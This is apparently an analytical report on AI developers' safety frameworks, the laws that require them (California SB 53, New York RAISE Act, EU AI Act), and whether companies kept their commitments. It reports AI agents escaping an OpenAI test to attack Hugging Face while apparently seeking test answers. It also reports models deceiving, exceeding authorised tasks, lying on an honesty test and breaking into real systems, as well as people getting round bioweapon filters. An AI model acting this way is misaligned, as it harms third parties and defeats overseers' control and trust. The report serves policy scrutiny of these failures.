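Meyer and Rowan, who are usually cited for the opposite view, accept part of this. They argue that people who take part also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", so the ceremony is not simply a fraud. The diversity research also offers some support. Contractors that had to write affirmative action plans typically put someone in charge of compliance, and some of their other diversity programmes then worked better than the same programmes elsewhere.

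If plans that began as paperwork usually came to change conduct, though, a mandate's effects should grow over time. In the toxics study, the extra reductions stopped after about six years. Factories may simply have run out of cheap improvements, but the result is no evidence that planning had started to change how they worked. American oil companies had been writing plans for worst-case spills for nearly two decades when the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded. In England, responsibility for environmental assessments had not significantly changed whom public bodies hired, although that study covered only a few years.

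Short and Toffel's results suggest that the outcome depends on an organisation's past record. Facilities with good records were more likely to keep their promises, while those with poor records, which had the most room to improve, often did not. Kalev and Dobbin found that paper policies can backfire, which is another reason not to rely on time alone. Edelman's work suggests that this could happen when managers and judges treat the existence of a policy as proof that the organisation has dealt with the problem, and stop looking for it.

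An organisation may also start following a plan it once ignored without reducing the harm the plan was meant to prevent. Under pressure to take the plan seriously, it will do more of what the plan describes, such as holding training sessions or completing checklists. If nobody measures the harm, the organisation can't find out that these activities aren't helping, and the staff who run them have a reason to keep them going.

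## What do frontier AI safety frameworks contain, and what does the law require of them?

AI developers were writing safety frameworks for nearly two years before any law required one. Most planning documents began with a government or funder asking for them, but safety frameworks were invented by a small nonprofit and a few companies. Lawmakers later based rules on them.

### How the frameworks began

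METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in 2023. Under such a policy, a developer would state in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and would stop building more capable ones until the protections improved. METR discussed the idea with developers before publishing it in late September. By then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released the first such policy, on 19 September. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

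Later that May, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. A few more companies signed afterwards. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found frameworks from 12 signatories and named six others, including the French company Mistral, that had still not published one.

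### From a test result to a safeguard

A typical framework starts with a threat, such as terrorists using a model to help make a biological weapon. The developer then describes how it will evaluate models for the relevant ability and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer also specifies those safeguards and who decides whether they are good enough. Together these steps make an if-then commitment: if a model reaches the threshold, the developer will have the safeguards in place or stop work.

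Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example. Under the company's policy at the time, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%.

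Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Its policy required stronger protection in either case. Anthropic therefore released the model with software that screens conversations and blocks help with such weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If these measures had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to use equally protective temporary ones or restrict the model.

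The commitment changed what Anthropic had to do next, but it left a lot to the company's judgement. The policy did not specify how large an improvement counted as "significantly" helping. The groups in the test were small, and a good written plan is far short of a working weapon. Given the same result, another company could have decided that the model was below the threshold and honestly claimed to have kept the same commitment.

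### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, and 100% if it dealt with it to the highest standard. The researchers gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

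Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company, to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%. The table's last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
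| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The frameworks are weakest at analysing risk, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, and many relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. OpenAI already scores as high on risk analysis as all the best provisions combined, so it has little to learn from its competitors' documents. On governance, by contrast, a company could score more than three times the median by copying what others have already promised. But seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like an executive in charge of risk.

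Most frameworks also cover only two to four kinds of danger, usually without explaining why they leave out others. Cohere did explain that it excluded the risk that a model might act autonomously or copy itself because research on the subject was immature. None of the 12 frameworks committed to a process for discovering dangers that nobody had listed, and all scored 10% or less on this. On the risk of losing control of a model, most developers described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

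The low median score of 18% depends heavily on the criteria used. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. The gap between the median and the score for the best provisions combined is more informative, because at least one company has already put each of those provisions in writing. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

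The scores assess only the written frameworks, just as the studies of data management plans graded only the plans. A company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. This partly explains why Meta (21%) scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (20%). Meta's framework sets out concrete scenarios, including one in which a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

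The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about the documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to early June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and Elon Musk's xAI a D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index concludes that companies are publishing fuller frameworks, but that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

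The last of these weaknesses affects the final step of an if-then commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of its executives. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its index also grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so the two assessments are not fully independent. But readers can easily check whether a framework names a decision-maker.

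### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first US state law to require these frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

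Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risk from models it uses internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must follow the framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does.

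The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It leaves each company to decide how likely such a disaster has to be before the company must act, and which safeguards are adequate.

Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about, and loss of control over a model or theft of its weights if someone is hurt or killed as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

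A company that breaks these rules, including by departing from its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. Many of the promises begin with "may", which makes violations harder to identify.

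*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. But the statute provides for only limited verification. No official has to approve a framework, and there are no regular inspections. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but companies write those summaries themselves, which makes them a weak check. The paper acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

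### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law largely copies California's. It drops the ban, leaving rules on what developers must write and report, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

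The amended act still goes further than SB 53 in two ways. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make further rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has had to comply with it yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law. It argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

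The European Union's rules are more demanding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission approved it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

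A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code names four risks that every framework must address: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also requires outside evaluators to test a model before release, with some exceptions. But companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues found this to be the weakest part of their frameworks.

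The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

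Under EU law, companies send their frameworks to the regulator and have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. In California, the public can read the whole framework except for trade secrets and other sensitive passages, but no state official has to assess it. The table shows who does what under each law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
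|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The company, on topics listed in the law | The company, on topics listed in the law; a state office can add rules | The company, within a Code drafted by outside experts |
| Who checks it? | Nobody has to approve it; the attorney general can sue | The state office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
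| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputes the accusation.

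A more serious test came in July, when about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test, and that they got into five customer datasets.

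In this attack, an AI company lost control of its own models, one of the dangers SB 53 was written to address. But California said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The clause on deceptive models might have applied, but it requires evidence that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has. Within weeks, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

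On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was secure while failing "to comply with its own internal policies".

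That last allegation sounds like a violation of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites only California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That is the figure in the unfair-competition law, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The suit is therefore not a straightforward action for SB 53's penalties, though SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair-competition law also lets the state base a claim on the violation of another statute.

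A prosecutor might have good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 makes a company follow its published framework, but OpenAI's "internal policies" may include promises the framework does not contain. To prove deception, the state can use anything OpenAI told the public, including blog posts. A nuisance claim also lets a judge order the company to change how it tests models, whereas the main remedy in SB 53 is a fine.

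The case also shows how little the state learned from compulsory reporting. OpenAI told investigators from Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Many of the incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without the details.

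OpenAI rejects the accusation that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards, and created a system for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. He added that it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

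Others have also been looking for ways around SB 53, which lets only the attorney general sue for penalties. Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill that would tighten the rules and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). SB 53 lets each company choose when it will slow down, and a legal speed limit would take away at least part of that choice.

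## Have AI companies done what their safety frameworks say?

California's lawsuit may establish whether OpenAI kept its promises about testing its models safely. No court has examined most of the other promises in these frameworks, so the evidence about them comes from the companies' own accounts, journalists, and watchdogs that compare each company's framework with what it publishes about each new model. This evidence can sometimes settle whether a company kept a promise, but it rarely shows what the company would have done without it.

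### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic believes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) changed its conduct. It had hoped the policy would act as a "forcing function", meaning that staff would finish safeguards sooner because a model couldn't launch without them. In a review of the earlier versions, published with the third, Anthropic (2026) reports that this worked. Its main example is the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it developed to comply with the policy and switched on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

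Two details support this account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. A written threshold gives a company a reason to prepare early, because managers know in advance what could delay a launch. Anthropic also released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4, but applied the stricter standard only to Opus 4. If it had wanted the filters mainly for publicity, it could have advertised them on both.

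But a careful company with no written policy might also have given more protection to its more capable model. Anthropic wrote the policy because it was already worried about such weapons, and that worry could explain the filters too. The policy probably had more effect on when the filters were ready and how much work went into them than on whether Anthropic built them at all. Anthropic also says it could introduce them at reasonable cost, so the promise was fairly easy to keep.

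Even in this case, adherence depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own policy, which required measures that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm, but acknowledged that others could read the policy as requiring protection against every route.

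The obstacles were substantial in testing. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. However, the filters Anthropic put into its products were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). This suggests the danger is real, although the evidence is again the company's own account.

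Anthropic says that some other companies have added filters like its own. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed its threshold.

The frameworks may have led both companies to the same decision, but the companies also had similar test results and similar reasons to fear being blamed for an attack. Comparing them with companies that had no framework would help to separate these explanations, although a fair comparison would be hard to make. Mistral, for example, had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked in 2025. But it lets other people download and run its models, and it can't run its own filters on those copies.

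### Models that OpenAI held back

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools and little human direction, it could find previously unknown security flaws and use them to break into many well-defended systems. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

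Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model in stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity because of the finding. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also said only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

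OpenAI seems to have followed its framework well here. It tested for a danger, announced that its model had crossed the threshold, and added safeguards before the release, even though it had a commercial reason to decide that the model fell just short. It is harder to say whether the new safeguards were strong enough, because OpenAI judged that too.

It is less clear whether the framework caused the slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, which would have made most companies more careful with a model that was good at hacking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the slowdown by citing a broader promise than the cybersecurity threshold. He said the company had always planned to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

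Anthropic had also restricted the release of its Mythos model earlier in the year, a step that Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares to OpenAI's staged release. Anthropic did this even though cyberattacks are not among the core threats in its risk reports. A company can evidently hold back a model that is good at hacking without a threshold that requires it, so OpenAI might have staged its release without one too.

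Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI's next release by several weeks.

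OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is a bigger visible change than most planning documents in other fields have produced. But "company standards" could include requirements that are not in the published framework. If the model failed one of those, the decision was responsible but is weak evidence that the framework changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to shelve the model, and might have done so without a framework. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or strays from its task, and a second incident like the one in July would have been very damaging.

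A company may also withhold a model for reasons other than restraint. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best public one. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). If so, its safety policy played no part in the decision not to release Model 2.

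### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI under SB 53, has also accused Google and xAI of failing to follow their frameworks. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes all three cases. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, so the companies' replies matter as much as the accusations.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity, one level below critical. Gallagher says that under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

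OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the company had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

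OpenAI broke a promise if its critics are right. On OpenAI's own reading it did not, but the promise hardly constrains the company until it can measure the ability that would trigger it. Either way, OpenAI released the model without measures that clearly met the disputed standard, so this part of the framework had no visible effect on the release. The "high" rating may still have prompted other safeguards, such as those against using the model for hacking.

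Google's framework commits it to re-evaluating a model if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, a very large improvement on the previous version's 45.1%. Gallagher compares the new score with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is less fair because that model was not using the slower mode.

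When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the updated Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean that the public used the newer model for seven days before Google acknowledged that it existed.

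Google may have kept its promise, since the words she quotes commit it to evaluating an updated model, and the company says it did. But outsiders have only a spokesperson's word for this, and the first answer relied on tests of an older model. Even if Google ran extra tests, it might have run them without a framework, because large companies usually test products before launch.

The case against xAI is the simplest, because its framework set a numerical limit. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version that August, which barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it has reason to believe are false. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

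xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this, since MASK tests what a model says in conversation, and a programmer may care more about whether the code runs. But Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater when a model can act by itself, as coding agents do. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into the framework it had published a week earlier. This is the clearest failure of adherence of the three, and the limit evidently had no effect on that release.

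Another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, later scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest to pass, in which case the limit had some effect. English solar developers similarly proposed farms just below 50 megawatts to avoid a slower approval process. But this is only one model, and it might have scored 49% anyway. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could move a result near 50% by about three points in either direction, so a single score of 49% does not show that a model is under the limit.

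xAI set a numerical limit and published its model's score, so anyone could see that it had missed its target. The disputes with OpenAI and Google are about what "ambiguous" wording meant and whether an unpublished test took place. A watchdog that looks for broken promises will therefore tend to catch companies that made precise ones, even if their rivals are no more careful.

### Eleven months without filters

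The most serious known lapse involved the same safeguards that Anthropic presents as its policy's main success. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that its filters against biological misuse had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where people hold conversations with its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, most of them contractors, had access to the models without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters, along with the records that would have alerted reviewers.

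Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 allowed some users to be exempt from the filters, but Anthropic said it vetted these users manually, checking whether their organisations were legitimate and kept information secure. The contractors received the same kind of access without that check. Outside vendors vetted them instead, and Anthropic now says that many of these vendors did not screen people well enough. In the terms used here, this was a failure of adherence that lasted nearly a year.

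Afterwards, Anthropic used one of its models to search every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave, which left 62 others. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations covered knowledge that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

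This is reassuring but incomplete. Reading flagged conversations reveals false alarms, but estimating how much the model missed would require reading a sample of the unflagged ones too. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. That fits its view that an amateur would need weeks of guidance to make such a weapon. But the average person on these platforms had more than 2,600 exchanges, so some people could have obtained a lot of guidance over many short conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also questions whether long conversations are necessary, since someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer.

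Despite the lapse, the filters still covered Anthropic's public products, which an attacker could reach without first being hired. But anyone judging adherence from the company's published documents would have concluded that the safeguards applied to everyone except a few carefully checked users.

The public learned of the gap because Anthropic's own policy now requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. SB 53 probably did not require the disclosure, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such risk reports but says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures that it didn't have to. Requiring Anthropic to write about its risks therefore seems to have changed what it told the public, although the company says it also wanted to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival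 has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

Anthropic did not find the gap when it wrote its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off. It had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In its August report, Anthropic raised the February assessment from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. That inference is sensible, and it applies at least as strongly to companies that have not looked for such problems.

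Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms from an outside tip, because its own monitoring had not flagged it. A few contractors had found a way to use models beyond their assigned work for about two weeks without the biological filters. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. To its credit, Anthropic stopped this within 90 minutes of finding out. It says that nobody took the models' weights or reached customers' data.

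### Promises to the White House

These cases come from closely scrutinised companies, so they may not be typical. A broader study covers earlier promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

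OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but 17% matches the scores it reports for individual companies.)

These scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate document from the company. Most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on guarding weights don't mainly develop models, so they may have had little to protect.

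The scores can also overstate what companies have done. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that don't make such models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other actions undermined them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

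Even a perfect score would not have shown that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. For example, all 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model will do that anyway. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first seven were already doing more of what the White House asked than that they took the commitments more seriously.

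Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report, six months after making such promises, what they have done about each one. This would help most if companies also had to describe what they were doing before they made the promises, because otherwise they could list existing practices as achievements.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can check some promises themselves, such as whether a company published a framework or released a model above its own numerical limit. Checking most others requires information that only the company has. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed these frameworks, got some of that information when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal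 review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

With that access, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but METR considered it a significant problem with how the company presented its evidence. It also recommended a larger survey with better questions. But METR was reviewing the section on whether AI could automate AI research, so it had no particular reason to come across the contractors.

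Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but did not request one in August. Anthropic did ask its own Mythos 5 model to compare part of the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes, described what the model had read as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for removing all mention of one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, according to The Next Web. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but its review shows that the internal record contains important evidence that the public can't judge.

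Even Congress has had trouble getting details. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents it had not noticed at the time. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, lists questions that the company did not fully answer, including which models and dates the review covered and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

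Counting known failures can make companies that disclose less look better. Anthropic's failures are well known largely because it published them, so it would look worse than companies that have never searched for their own. But grading companies on what they publish rewards those that write a lot. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill the gaps in its AI Safety Index with a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the latest one, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

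Evidence that a framework changed a company's behaviour is even harder to get than evidence that the company followed it. It would include the launch dates the company planned before it saw its test results, the safeguards its engineers wanted to build anyway, and the projects it dropped because they might have crossed a threshold. If managers abandoned a dangerous training run at the planning stage because of a framework, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

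## What happens when a safety framework becomes costly to keep?

A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it. Researchers normally need an ethics board's approval to change a protocol, but nobody outside an AI company has to agree before it weakens a promise. California's SB 53 only requires the company to publish and explain the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Rewriting also distorts any measure of adherence, because a company can avoid a recorded violation by weakening a promise just before it would have broken it.

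Anthropic made several small changes of this kind before 2026. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its next policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security, it dropped the requirement that this security prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

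Anthropic gave decent reasons for the changes. Rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and the danger it was guarding against came mainly from large numbers of users, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. But each change made the policy easier to satisfy, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change if the old rule had been easy to keep.

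### Version 3.0

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That implied Anthropic would pause if the measures weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops this language. Anthropic plans to put some safeguards in place whatever its competitors do. It separately recommends more demanding safeguards to the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

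Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, compare the two versions. The main differences are these:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
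| A model that can do all of a junior researcher's work | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has reduced the risks | No longer a threshold |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular assessment | A risk report every three to six months |

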